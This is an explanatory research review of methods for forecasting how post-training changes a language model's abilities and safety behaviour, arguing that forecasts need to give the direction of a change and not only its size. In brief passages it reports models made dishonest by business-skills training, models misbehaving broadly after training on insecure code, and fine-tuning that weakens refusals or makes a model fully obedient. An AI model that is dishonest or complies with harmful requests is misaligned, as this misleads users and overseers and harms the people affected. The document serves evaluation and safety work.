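# Predicting the direction, not just the size, of capability and safety changes from training

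## What a forecast of training effects has to say

Post-training is any training that developers apply to a language model after pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. Developers use post-training to turn a text predictor into an assistant, or to adapt an assistant to a field such as law or medicine. Post-training often has side effects, which are changes to things the developers did not mean to alter. For example, a model trained on mathematics problems may answer history questions slightly worse or refuse fewer dangerous requests.

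Researchers have begun to build tools that forecast the side effects of training. Some estimate only how far each ability or behaviour will move, while others also try to predict whether it will rise or fall. Direction matters most for safety, because a large change in how often a model refuses dangerous requests may be a large improvement or a large failure.

### Post-training methods

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts together with good answers. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until those answers become more probable. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, give the standard formula for the loss, the quantity that SFT tries to make small:

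loss = − average of log p(answer | prompt)

The loss falls as the model assigns a higher probability p to the answers in the data.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers first fit a separate "reward model" to people's choices and then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Developers typically apply DPO after SFT, according to *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data.

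In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses. A reward model or a fixed rule (such as a check on the final number in a maths problem) scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. This makes forecasting harder in practice, because most of the responses don't exist before training starts, whereas anyone can read the responses used in SFT and DPO beforehand.

### Why training in one domain changes others

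A language model uses the same parameters for all its answers, whether it is answering a legal question or refusing a request. An update that makes one answer more probable therefore also changes the probabilities of answers to other prompts, some strongly and others hardly at all.

Gradients describe this spillover. The gradient for a training example is a list with one number per parameter, and each number gives how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased a little. A training step moves the parameters a short way against the gradient. For a small step on example A, the effect on example B is roughly:

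change in loss on B ≈ − step size × (gradient on A · gradient on B)

The dot stands for the inner product, which is found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Training on A also makes the answer to B more probable if the inner product is positive, and less probable if it is negative.

Training a model to refuse harmful prompts can also make it refuse harmless ones. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts answered with refusals. The two larger models then refused more than 90% of harmful prompts, but they also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that only look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). During the early and middle phases of training, the probability of a refusal reached about 10% even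 for normal prompts, such as a request to describe how a hurricane forms.

Lu and colleagues attribute the spillover to the gradients of harmful prompts and their harmless look-alikes, which stayed highly similar throughout training. Their analysis is greatly simplified, since it covers only the first token (word or piece of a word) of each answer. Their similarity measure also cannot be negative, so it shows how strongly training on one prompt affects another, but not the direction of the effect. The direction came from the data, where the answer to every harmful prompt was a refusal.

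Other side effects are much harder to anticipate. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) lists several from earlier research. Training on insecure code led models to behave badly on unrelated topics, and training on outdated bird names led a model to answer as if it were the 19th century. Developers also encounter such effects in practice. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic traced some of the dishonesty of the previous model, Claude Opus 4.7, to training in business skills.

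### Size, direction and value

To measure a side effect, testers run the same test on the model before and after training and subtract:

change = score after training − score before training

Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful requests before training and 62% after. The change is −18 percentage points, so its size is 18 points and its direction is down. Whether the change is good depends on the kind of request. This fall is bad because the requests were harmful, but the same fall on harmless requests would be welcome.

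An increase in refusals can be an improvement on some requests and a regression on others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports a test of the model as a coding agent on 61 malicious requests and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, each run ten times. Sonnet 5 refused 92.37% of the malicious requests, up from 76.60% for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the permitted requests, the success rate fell from 97.33% to 91.55%, and Anthropic observed that Sonnet 5 refused these more often too. The two models belong to different generations and differ in far more than one training run, so these figures cannot show the effect of any particular dataset.

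The direction of a change depends on how testers define the score. A falling success rate and a rising refusal rate can describe the same behaviour, so a forecast of "up" or "down" means little unless the forecaster names the score.

Refusal is also an imperfect measure of safety. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) compares two automatic judges, one for harmfulness and one for compliance, on responses from models at successive stages of fine-tuning on ordinary instructions. Compliance was generally more common than harm, so some responses were neither refusals nor harmful. A fall in refusals can therefore overstate a loss of safety.

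The choice of measuring instrument can make a behaviour appear to rise or fall when it has not changed. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) describes an experiment that trains a model on 2,000 school maths problems and then measures refusals on 420 harmful prompts, with 350 harmless ones as a control. The experiment uses a language model as the judge because simple text matching can miss refusals in fine-tuned models, depending on their style. If training changes only the wording of refusals, a text matcher may wrongly record a drop in their number.

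A measured change can also be due to chance, especially if it is small. On most tests, the sign of a −0.2 point change would be noise. Ye and colleagues first estimate how often the starting model shows a behaviour, and conclude that a dataset caused it only if the rate after training is above the 95% confidence interval for the starting rate.

### A ranking without signs

The figures in this table are invented. They describe an ordinary assistant before and after some post-training.

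| Behaviour | Before | After | Change (points) | Rank by size | Value | After, with opposite signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful requests | 80% | 62% | −18 | 1 | Bad | 98% |
| Refuses harmless requests that look harmful | 20% | 9% | −11 | 2 | Good | 31% |
| Agrees with a user's factual mistake | 30% | 36% | +6 | 3 | Bad | 24% |
| Answers law questions correctly | 55% | 53% | −2 | 4 | Bad | 57% |

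An unsigned forecast, which predicts only size, could rank the four behaviours correctly by size of change and still fit the last column as well as the "After" column. In one column the model has lost more than a fifth of its refusals of harmful requests, while in the other it refuses nearly all such requests. Exact sizes would not help, because the numbers 18, 11, 6 and 2 are compatible with sixteen combinations of rises and falls.

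A signed forecast, which includes direction, would remove that ambiguity, but someone would still have to judge whether the change is acceptable. The model in the table refuses fewer harmless requests, which its users will like, but it also refuses fewer harmful ones. How much more compliance with harmful requests is worth accepting in exchange for fewer refusals of harmless ones depends on who uses the model and for what.

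Whether some changes are good or bad depends on how the model is used. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck et al., 2026) found that SFT on a mixture of legal and general data cut the verbosity of Llama models by 35.8% relative to the originals. Shorter answers might suit a lawyer in a hurry but not a student. The paper cautions that some of the changes it measured are trade-offs that depend on the application, not simple damage.

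### Before training and after it

*CapTrack* compares models after training is complete. It runs about 19,300 test items from 28 existing benchmarks on the original and post-trained models and reports the relative difference. In one case, training an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model on legal data raised its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.4% and its score for following instructions by 0.7%, but lowered its performance across languages by 16.4%.

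Subtracting one score from the other gives the direction of a change, but only for what the tests cover. Someone who had run only the first two tests would have concluded that almost nothing had happened. In the legal experiments, a single test of "refusal" would likewise have caught only part of the change. DPO slightly reduced refusals of unsafe requests, by 7.1% for Llama models and 1.1% for Qwen models, and SFT made Llama and Gemma models much more likely to refuse tasks with incomplete instructions.

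A forecast in the strict sense comes before training. The forecaster may use the training data, the starting model and the test questions, but not the trained model. Ye and colleagues name several approaches: asking a general-purpose language model to read the data and predict what will happen, screening the data with methods that examine a model's internal workings, and training a specialised model to make the predictions. They separate these from methods used after training, such as tracing a behaviour back to the examples that caused it.

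A comparison after training is the only way to find out whether a forecast was right. It costs more than a forecast because developers must first pay for the training run, and by then they may already have built a product on the result.

### What a forecast is for

Ye and colleagues point out that there are too many possible side effects to check them all. Testers can use a forecast to decide where to look first, and for that purpose knowing the size of a change is often enough. If a model's refusals are likely to change a great deal, they are worth testing carefully whether they increase or decrease.

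A developer choosing training data needs to know which subjects a model is likely to get worse at, so they can add examples from those subjects to the training mix. A ranking by size of change alone will guide this choice well if the developer has good reason to think that nearly all the changes will be declines. Otherwise, the developer may spend effort protecting a subject that would have improved.

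Whether to train on a dataset depends most on the direction of its effects. Ye and colleagues hope their collection of datasets will help others build monitors that flag unsafe side effects before a model reaches users. A monitor that reported only "large change in refusals" would raise the same alarm for data that makes a model safer and data that makes it more dangerous. Developers who rejected everything it flagged would lose useful safety training data, and those who learned to ignore it would train on dangerous data.

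### What forecasters can read from the starting model

Besides gradients, most forecasting tools that look inside a model use its activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing text. Activations differ from one text to the next, whereas the parameters stay the same until somebody trains the model. Researchers can record activations on the training data and on test questions without training the model.

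In activation steering, researchers strengthen or weaken a behaviour by adding a vector, a fixed list of numbers, to a model's activations while it runs. The parameters do not change, so the effect ends when the researchers stop adding the vector. Steering also has side effects, and *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) presents a way to predict them from runs without steering. The method estimates how the added vector will travel through the model and how strongly a detector for each other behaviour will then respond to it.

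Raw activations are hard to interpret because each number usually helps represent many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of them active at once, and then approximately reconstructs the original activations from that list. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept, such as a mathematical definition or a pattern of grammar. Zhang and colleagues used SAEs with 16,384 features for a Llama model and 28,672 for a Qwen model. They used these SAEs to build a score that predicts how much a model's results in different subjects will change, but not in which direction.

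## Scores that rank which domains will move

The SAE-based Transferability Score (STS), which Zhang and colleagues published in March 2026, ranks subjects by how much a model's test results in them are likely to change after SFT. Calculating it requires the starting model, an SAE for that model, a few training examples and some questions from each subject, but not the fine-tuned model. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers cannot yet predict which domains will "benefit or deteriorate" from a given kind of post-training. STS only partly solves this problem, because it predicts how much results will change but not whether they will improve or worsen.

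### How the score works

STS relies on in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from worked examples in its prompt while its parameters stay the same. Earlier studies found that in-context learning and SFT often affect a model in similar ways, so Zhang and colleagues use worked examples as an imperfect preview of training that takes little compute.

They first look for the SAE features that training is likely to change. They run the model on a training question by itself, and again with two other training questions and their answers placed before it. For each feature j, with activation h_j, they calculate:

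shift of feature j = average of [h_j(question alone) − h_j(question after examples)]²

They keep the 100 features with the largest shifts. If the training data is mathematical, most of these should be features for mathematical ideas.

They then measure how closely each target domain is connected with those 100 features. One version of the score, STS-act, adds up how active the features are on the domain's questions:

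STS-act(domain) = average of Σ h_j(question alone)

The other version, STS-ICL, adds up how much the features respond when five worked examples from the domain come before the question:

STS-ICL(domain) = average of Σ [h_j(question after examples) − h_j(question alone)]²

In both formulas, Σ means a sum over the 100 features. A domain that barely involves these features gets a low score, which is a forecast that training will hardly affect it. The scores have no natural unit, so a score of 3 does not mean a change of 3 percentage points. Converting scores to percentage points requires fitting a line to results from already trained models. Without such results, the scores can only rank the domains.

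### Where the sign disappears

The invented figures below show what squaring does when Zhang and colleagues select features.

| Feature | Question alone | After examples | Change | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebraic steps | 0.5 | 2.5 | +2.0 | 4.00 |
| Short final answers | 3.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 | 4.00 |
| Names of rivers | 1.0 | 1.1 | +0.1 | 0.01 |

The features for algebraic steps and short answers changed in opposite directions, but both have a shift of 4. Both would be on the list, but the list would not show which one rose.

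STS-act cannot recover the sign, because the SAEs in the paper produce only zero or positive activations, so their sum is never negative. Suppose the features for algebraic steps and short answers have activations of 0.8 and 0.6 on engineering questions. The score is 1.4, and it would be the same if the worked examples had weakened the algebra feature and strengthened the short-answer feature. STS-ICL also loses the sign, because it squares the differences a second time.

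Keeping the signs of the feature changes would show which features grow stronger, but not whether a stronger feature helps the model answer correctly. A feature for long derivations might help with one engineering problem and cause a mistake on another. Predicting whether a score will rise or fall also requires an estimate of how each feature affects the score, which gradients can in principle provide.

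Zhang and colleagues tested whether the features matter for performance. They ranked features by how much SFT on maths had changed them, set the top ones to zero and measured accuracy on a maths test. Accuracy dropped quickly, whereas zeroing random features did little harm. But this experiment removes features, so it cannot show what happens when training makes one slightly stronger or weaker.

The evaluation discards the sign as well, since Zhang and colleagues compare STS with the absolute change in each domain.

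### Predicted and actual feature changes

STS can work only if worked examples and SFT change roughly the same features. To check this, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on LIMO, a set of 817 maths problems with detailed solutions, and compared the model's features before and after training.

The 100 features that SFT changed most accounted for 25% of the total change, although they make up less than 0.4% of the SAE's features. They included 57 of the 100 features picked out using the worked examples, whereas 100 features chosen at random would include less than one on average. The overlap was much lower when Zhang and colleagues repeated this with raw activations, where the effect of training is spread more evenly.

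The features also had the right subject matter. Zhang and colleagues asked a language model to label each feature as maths, code or dialogue based on the texts that activated it most, and the model labelled 93 of the predicted 100 as maths. In a related check, 63% of a sample of maths features were among the 500 with the largest predicted shifts, compared with 7% of a sample of code features.

The 57% overlap shows that the same features moved, but not whether a feature that became stronger with worked examples also became stronger after SFT.

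### Correlations with measured changes

For the main test, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on LIMO and evaluated them on MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 domains. They calculated the Pearson correlation between STS and the size of the change in each domain. A correlation of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means there is no linear relation.

| Model | STS-act | STS-ICL |
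|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Gemma2-9B-Instruct | 0.60 | 0.77 |

STS-ICL is more consistent than STS-act, although STS-act did better on Qwen. The squared correlation, which is the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for, is about 60% to 66% for STS-ICL. For STS-act, it ranges from 36% on Gemma to 80% on Qwen.

Simpler predictors did far worse on Qwen. The similarity between a domain's activations and those of the training data had a correlation of only 0.11 with the size of the change, and raw activations had a correlation of 0.03. Even comparing the model's activations before and after SFT, which requires the trained model, gave a correlation of only 0.61. Most of the predictive accuracy therefore seems to come from selecting the features that training will change.

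Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen on Python coding problems and on a dataset about men's mental health. For the coding problems, STS-ICL had a correlation of 0.77 with the resulting changes, and the predicted and actual top 100 features overlapped by 62%. For the mental health data, the correlation was 0.71 and the overlap was 57%. So the method is not limited to maths data, though they tested this on only one model.

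Zhang and colleagues report correlations above 0.7 in the paper's abstract and above 0.75 in the abstract on the conference website. STS-ICL exceeds 0.75 in the maths experiments, but the health result is below 0.75 and STS-act on Gemma is below 0.7.

### How many domains each correlation covers

These correlations come from fewer than 14 domains. For each model, Zhang and colleagues selected "four MMLU-Pro domains with the largest and smallest performance shifts", which could mean four in total or four at each end. Either way, they left out domains with mid-sized shifts, which are the hardest to rank correctly.

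Selecting the extremes tends to raise a correlation. If r is the correlation over all the domains and u is the spread (standard deviation) of the selected changes divided by the spread of all of them, a standard formula gives the correlation after selection:

r(selected) = r × u / √(1 + r² × (u² − 1))

For Llama's published changes, u is about 1.24 if only the four largest and four smallest are kept, and about 1.55 if only the two largest and two smallest are kept. A correlation of 0.60 over all 14 domains would rise to about 0.68 in the first case and 0.76 in the second. These figures are rough because the formula assumes a linear relation, but they suggest that selection could account for a good part of the gap between a moderate correlation and a strong one.

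With so few points, the correlations could also be due to chance. Two unrelated sets of four numbers will have a correlation of at least 0.77, positive or negative, about 23% of the time, and two sets of eight will about 2.5% of the time. Zhang and colleagues repeated each experiment three times and concluded from the small variation, 0.01 to 0.03, that the correlations are statistically significant. The repeats show that the result is stable for these domains, but they don't increase the number of domains tested.

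Engineering may also account for much of the correlation. It changed most in all three models, by 11.97 points in Llama, 9.80 in Qwen and 9.29 in Gemma, where the next largest change was only 3.66 points. A score that ranked engineering first but ordered the other domains poorly could still correlate highly with the results.

### Failure under reinforcement learning

STS did not predict the effects of reinforcement learning well. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen on a set of maths problems with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, and calculated STS-ICL as before, with reference solutions as the worked examples. STS-ICL correlated only weakly with the changes on MMLU-Pro.

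Zhang and colleagues suspected that the worked examples had picked out the wrong features. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own responses, which may differ a lot from the reference solutions. The predicted features overlapped much less with those that actually changed than they had under SFT. When the researchers replaced the predicted features with the 100 that had changed most, the correlation became strong again.

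The method's links between features and domains therefore seem to hold for reinforcement learning too, but its predictions of which features will change do not. The corrected version requires the trained model, so developers can use it to avoid some testing but not to predict what training will do.

### How often "always down" is right

Zhang and colleagues explain why they predict only the size of a change. After SFT on LIMO, performance fell in nearly every domain and the domains differed mainly in how far it fell, so ranking them by the size of the change also ranked them by damage.

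The signed results in their appendix let us check how far this holds. The table below counts the 13 named subjects and leaves out the catch-all domain "other".

| Model | Falls | Rises | No change | "Always down" correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 13 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 11 | 2 | 0 | 85% |
| Gemma2-9B-Instruct | 11 | 1 | 1 | 85% |
| All three | 35 | 3 | 1 | 90% |

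A majority-sign baseline always predicts the more common direction. Here it is right in 35 of 39 cases, without using any information about the models or the data. Small changes, which may be noise, do not explain the result. Among changes of at least one point, 20 were falls and two were rises, so the same prediction would be right 91% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues lost little in this experiment by ignoring direction. Their data could hardly have tested a forecast of direction anyway, because always predicting a drop would look very accurate, and three rises are too few to show whether a better method could predict them.

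The three exceptions follow no obvious pattern. Biology rose by 1.53 points in Qwen but fell slightly in Llama and Gemma. Maths rose by 1.41 points in Gemma but fell in the other two models, even though all three had trained on maths. History rose by only 0.26 points in Qwen. No subject rose in more than one model, so biology's rise in Qwen would not have helped anyone predict its change in Gemma.

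The maths results also depend on the test, so a forecast that maths will fall can be right on one test and wrong on another. Qwen's maths score on MMLU-Pro fell by 2.89 points, but its accuracy on Math-LightEval, another maths test, rose from 74.7% to 81.3% after the same training. Question format may be part of the reason, since the LIMO solutions end with a final answer in a box, whereas MMLU-Pro is multiple choice.

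The "always down" finding comes from SFT on 817 maths problems. Other training data may have a different effect, as the legal data in *CapTrack* did for one Qwen model. The published signed results for STS cover only the LIMO runs, so they don't show whether the code and health data also lowered nearly every score.

### Adding data to the domains at risk

Zhang and colleagues suggest using STS to allocate extra training data, adding more from domains with higher scores.

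They tried this on Qwen with engineering, which had fallen most, and law, which had fallen least. They split MMLU-Pro into training and test halves and added 220 engineering and law questions from the training half to LIMO, using Qwen's own responses from before fine-tuning as the answers. The added examples trained the model to keep answering such questions as it had before.

More engineering data improved engineering results substantially, but more law data made little difference to law results. When Zhang and colleagues divided the 220 examples in proportion to the two STS values, the model performed about equally well in both domains. It also kept most of the benefit of the maths training, scoring 80.1% on Math-LightEval, compared with 81.3% without the added examples.

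The remedy appears to work when the domains at risk are declining. But Zhang and colleagues already knew that both domains had fallen, so the experiment did not test what happens when STS flags a domain that would have improved. The added questions also came from the same benchmark as the test, so some of the gain may reflect practice with the benchmark's format.

Qwen's biology result shows how the rule could go wrong. Biology rose by 1.53 points and law fell by 0.19, so a developer who followed the rule with a perfect forecast of size would add about eight times as much biology data as law data. The extra biology examples would contain the model's old answers and might pull its biology score back towards the old, lower level.

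### MNEME, a comparison after training

*Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents MNEME, a method that looks for side effects by comparing the original model with the trained one. It can therefore run only after training, although the paper's subtitle uses the word "predicting". Its advantage is that it needs neither the training data nor a separate test for every possible side effect.

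MNEME uses a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that re-expresses the activations of two models as one shared list of features and then reconstructs each model's activations separately. Kassem and colleagues trained their crosscoders on about 200 million tokens of general web text or chat conversations. To see how strongly a model uses a feature, they leave that feature out of the reconstruction and calculate how much of it would best fill the gap:

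β_j = the value of β that minimizes ‖activations − reconstruction without feature j − β × vector of feature j‖²

They calculate β_j for both models. A feature counts as amplified if its β_j is larger in magnitude after training, and as suppressed if it is smaller. In some experiments, they instead compare the lengths of the feature's vectors in the two models. A language model then describes each feature from the texts that activate it most, and the descriptions are sorted into categories such as chemistry or law.

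MNEME's output therefore shows a direction of change, but for a feature rather than a test score. The two may move together when the feature represents a subject, since a model with weaker chemistry features has probably lost some knowledge of chemistry. Changes in behaviour are harder to infer. For a model trained on ordinary instructions, Kassem and colleagues list a feature that responds to the word "serious" in descriptions of harm and health risks. If such a feature grew stronger, the model might be giving more warnings or more dangerous advice.

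Kassem and colleagues tested MNEME on several kinds of training. One was unlearning, which here aimed to remove a model's knowledge useful for building weapons, and another was SFT on insecure code. They also fine-tuned a Llama model on ten examples designed to make it fully obedient, and separately on Alpaca, a popular set of harmless instructions.

They compared MNEME with random guessing and with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which picked the categories it considered related to the training.

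| Training and what was tested | MNEME | Random | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning, Llama 3B: school and university subjects | 96% | 47% | 47% |
| Unlearning, Llama 8B: school and university subjects | 92% | 47% | 45% |
| Insecure code: MMLU-Pro domains | 92.2% | 50.0% | 46.2% |
| Insecure code: harmful behaviour | 68.2% | 49.7% | 27.9% |
| Obedience examples: harmful behaviour | 82.2% | 48.7% | 37.1% |
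| Harmless instructions: harmful behaviour | 92.9% | 49.9% | 94.1% |

A third unlearned model, Zephyr-7B, has two reported results, 88% in a chart and 98% in the text.

These accuracies are less impressive than they look. For the subject tests, Kassem and colleagues define accuracy as:

accuracy = number of declining subjects that MNEME flagged ÷ number of declining subjects

This measure is usually called recall, and it does not penalize false alarms. A method that flagged every subject would score 100%, so random guessing at around 50% is a weak baseline. The insecure-code results on MMLU-Pro also list a separate recall of 63.0%, which by this definition should equal the accuracy of 92.2%. However, 91.5% of the domains MNEME flagged there had declined, so it was not flagging everything.

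The subject tests cannot measure whether MNEME predicts direction correctly, because the list of correct answers contains only subjects that got worse. As with STS, the experimenters supply the direction.

The tests of harmful behaviour do use the sign. Kassem and colleagues asked a language model which feature descriptions matched harmful prompts or the trained model's responses to them. For example, a feature for the word "bomb" would match a prompt about making one. They measured how much these features overlapped with the amplified ones. This comes closer to a signed result, but testers had to know which harmful behaviour to look for. They could also have counted the harmful responses directly.

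GPT-4o did slightly better than MNEME on the harmless instructions, without access to either model's activations. Kassem and colleagues think GPT-4o probably inferred from general knowledge that ordinary instruction training can weaken a model's safety behaviour.

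## Why direction is harder to predict than size

STS squares every change, which removes its sign, but a tool that kept the signs could still predict the wrong direction. Training usually has many effects on a domain, some helpful and some harmful. Whether the score rises or falls depends on which effects are larger in total, so a small error in estimating them can reverse the forecast. Size is often easier to forecast, because a domain that shares many features with the training data will probably change a lot in one direction or the other.

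### The effect of one small step

The inner product of two gradients has a sign, so in principle it can predict direction. Write g_A for the gradient on the training data A, g_B for the gradient on domain B, and η for the learning rate, which sets the length of each step. One step of training changes the parameters as follows:

change in parameters = − η × g_A

Multiplying each slope in g_B by the change in its parameter and adding up the results gives the approximate effect on B:

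change in loss on B ≈ g_B · (change in parameters) = − η × (g_A · g_B)

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the step lowers the loss on B if the product is positive and raises it if the product is negative.

The approximation has an error of order η², according to *Reciprocity in Machine Learning* (2022). Halving the learning rate halves the predicted change but cuts the error to about a quarter. The rule therefore gives the right sign for a small enough step, unless the product is exactly zero.

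*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020) turned this rule into a method named TracIn. TracIn adds up the products over a training run to estimate how much each training example lowered or raised the loss on a test example. The paper calls training examples that lower the loss "proponents" and those that raise it "opponents".

The rule predicts loss rather than test scores. If training raises the probability of a correct answer from 20% to 30% while a wrong answer stays at 40%, the loss falls but the model still gives the wrong answer. A forecaster can therefore predict correctly that the loss will fall and be mistaken in expecting the score to rise.

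### Overlap and agreement

In a hypothetical model with two parameters, each controlling one feature, the training gradient is (3, 1). The table compares the inner product with a score that squares each feature's contribution before adding them up, much as STS squares the changes in its features.

| Training gradient | Domain gradient | Inner product | Loss on the domain | Squared overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
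| (3, 1) | (2, 5) | 6 + 5 = 11 | Falls | 36 + 25 = 61 |
| (3, 1) | (−2, −5) | −6 − 5 = −11 | Rises | 36 + 25 = 61 |
| (3, 1) | (2, −5) | 6 − 5 = 1 | Falls slightly | 36 + 25 = 61 |
| (3, 1.3) | (2, −5) | 6 − 6.5 = −0.5 | Rises slightly | 36 + 42.25 = 78.25 |

With a learning rate of 0.01, the loss on the domain in the top row would fall by 0.11, and the loss on the domain below it would rise by 0.11. Both domains depend heavily on the features that training changes, and a forecaster who knew only that could predict two large effects. To predict their directions, the forecaster would also need to know whether training moves each feature in the direction that lowers the loss on that domain.

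A forecaster can also use the lengths of the two gradients to bound the size of the effect, because their inner product can never exceed the product of their lengths in magnitude. Two long gradients make a large effect possible and a short one rules it out, but the sign depends on the angle between them.

### Cancellation

When the domain gradient is (2, −5), the two features have opposite effects that nearly cancel. Raising the second number in the training gradient from 1 to 1.3 reverses the direction. For the domain with gradient (2, 5), the same change would only raise the product from 11 to 12.5.

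Cancellation also makes size forecasts less accurate. The squared overlap is 61 whether the product is 11 or 1, so it greatly overestimates the effect on a domain where gains and losses cancel out. But a one-point error can make a direction forecast completely wrong, even though it leaves a size forecast roughly right.

In real models, which have billions of parameters, far more contributions can cancel each other out. Suppose that 10,000 equally large contributions affect the loss on a domain, and 5,050 of them lower it while 4,950 raise it. A forecaster who mistook 51 of the helpful contributions for harmful ones would predict the wrong direction, even with about 99.5% of the signs correct. Those mistakes would not change the total size of the contributions, which doesn't depend on their signs.

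The choice of optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into parameter changes, can also reverse the sign. Plain gradient descent moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient. Adam, a common alternative, divides each parameter's step by the typical recent size of its gradient, so on the first step it moves all parameters by about the same amount. A training gradient of (3, 1) then acts like (1, 1). For the domain with gradient (2, −5), the product changes from 6 − 5 = 1 to 2 − 5 = −3, so Adam raises a loss that plain gradient descent would have lowered. Thede and colleagues used a version of Adam for all the training runs in *CapTrack*.

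Training examples within a dataset can also work against each other. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) describes how to extend TracIn to whole datasets and warns that a few examples with unusually large gradients can make a method overestimate their influence. The usual correction divides out the lengths of the gradients and compares only their angles.

That correction can reverse the forecast for the whole dataset. If one example with a very long gradient has a product of 12 and ten ordinary examples each have a product of −1, the total is 2. If the long gradient is 12 times the length of the others, rescaling it to match reduces its product to 1, and the total becomes −9. Which total is more accurate depends on how the training handles long gradients. Many developers cap gradient length, as Thede and colleagues did for SFT.

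### Longer training

The rule describes a single small step, but post-training often takes hundreds or thousands. The gradients change as the parameters move, so a step that would have helped a domain at the start may harm it later.

Curvature, the rate at which a slope itself changes, can produce such a reversal even if training keeps moving in a straight line. Suppose the loss on a domain changes like this after t steps:

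change in loss = −0.4 t + 0.05 t²

The loss falls by 0.8 over the first four steps and then starts to rise. After eight steps it is back where it began, and after twelve it is 2.4 higher. A forecast based on the initial slope would have predicted a fall of 4.8 after twelve steps. So a forecast of direction should say which point in training it applies to.

TracIn partly solves this problem by recalculating the gradients at several saved points during training. But those points exist only once the training has run, so TracIn is better at explaining a change than forecasting it. The exact version also relies on simplifications that *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic, including the assumption that each step uses a single training example. Modern training can process hundreds of thousands or even millions at a time.

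Influence functions, an older family of methods, correct the inner product for curvature. They estimate how a fully trained model would differ if developers had left out a training example or given it more weight. Developers often stop post-training before the loss reaches its minimum, which makes a comparison with a retrained model hard to interpret. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) points out that the retrained model differs partly because it has had more training, not only because it lacks the example.

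Several experiments suggest that influence-function estimates become less reliable as training gets longer and models get larger. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) describes retraining an image classifier and BERT, an early language model, with a slightly changed loss but the same data order and random choices. The parameters diverged exponentially from the original ones, and the influence scores became worse at predicting changes in loss. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), the estimated and true changes in loss had a significant rank correlation only for a small network that classified handwritten digits.

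*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found similar problems with Llama 2 and Mistral models of about 7 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned the models on 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones, and checked whether each method could trace a harmful response back to a harmful example. For Llama 2, plain gradient products succeeded 95% of the time when half the examples were harmful, but 0.1% of the time when only 8% were. For Mistral, they succeeded 21.2% of the time in the 8% case. Comparing activations instead of gradients succeeded at least 96% of the time for both models.

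This test is about which examples mattered most, not whether a score will rise or fall, so it does not directly measure errors of direction. Li and colleagues also argue that parameters can change without a corresponding change in behaviour. If they are right, better estimates of the parameter changes would not be enough to predict direction.

### Noise in the measurements

Even a correct forecast can appear wrong, because a test measures a model's accuracy only approximately. Take a model that answers 70% of questions correctly in the long run, and test it on 500 random questions. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error, is:

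√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 500) ≈ 2.0 percentage points

The difference between two independent runs includes the chance errors of both, so its standard error is √2 times that of a single run, or about 2.9 points. The table shows how this affects falls of different sizes.

| True fall | Chance that it appears as a rise | Average measured change, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 2.3 points |
| 1 point | 37% | 2.4 points |
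| 2 points | 25% | 2.8 points |
| 5 points | 4% | 5.1 points |

When the true change is a fall of 1 point, the measured direction is wrong more than a third of the time. The measured size is also unreliable, since a fall of 1 point produces almost the same average measured size as no change. This noise has little effect on a ranking that only has to separate 10-point changes from 1-point changes. It has more effect on a count of correct signs, because the count gives small changes as much weight as large ones.

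Using more questions reduces the chance of getting the sign wrong, but slowly. If the true change is a fall of 1 point, reducing that chance to 5% would take about 11,400 questions per run.

Testers can do better by asking both models the same questions, because many of the answers will not change. The standard error then depends on the share of questions that the model used to get right and now gets wrong (lost), and the share that changed the other way (gained):

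standard error = √[(lost + gained − (gained − lost)²) ÷ number of questions]

If the model newly fails 8% of 500 questions after training and newly passes 7%, the standard error of the change in its score is about 1.7 points. A true fall of 1 point would then appear as a rise about 28% of the time.

Automatic judges also add some uncertainty. Thede and colleagues recalculated the changes in their judged scores with several language models as the judge, and the results had an average standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. This is small compared with most of the changes they found, but large enough to reverse the direction of a 1-point change.

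Reporting only statistically significant changes does not eliminate errors in direction or size. In 2014 the statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin proposed asking how often significant results have the wrong sign and by how much they exaggerate the true effect on average. They called these mistakes Type S (sign) and Type M (magnitude) errors.

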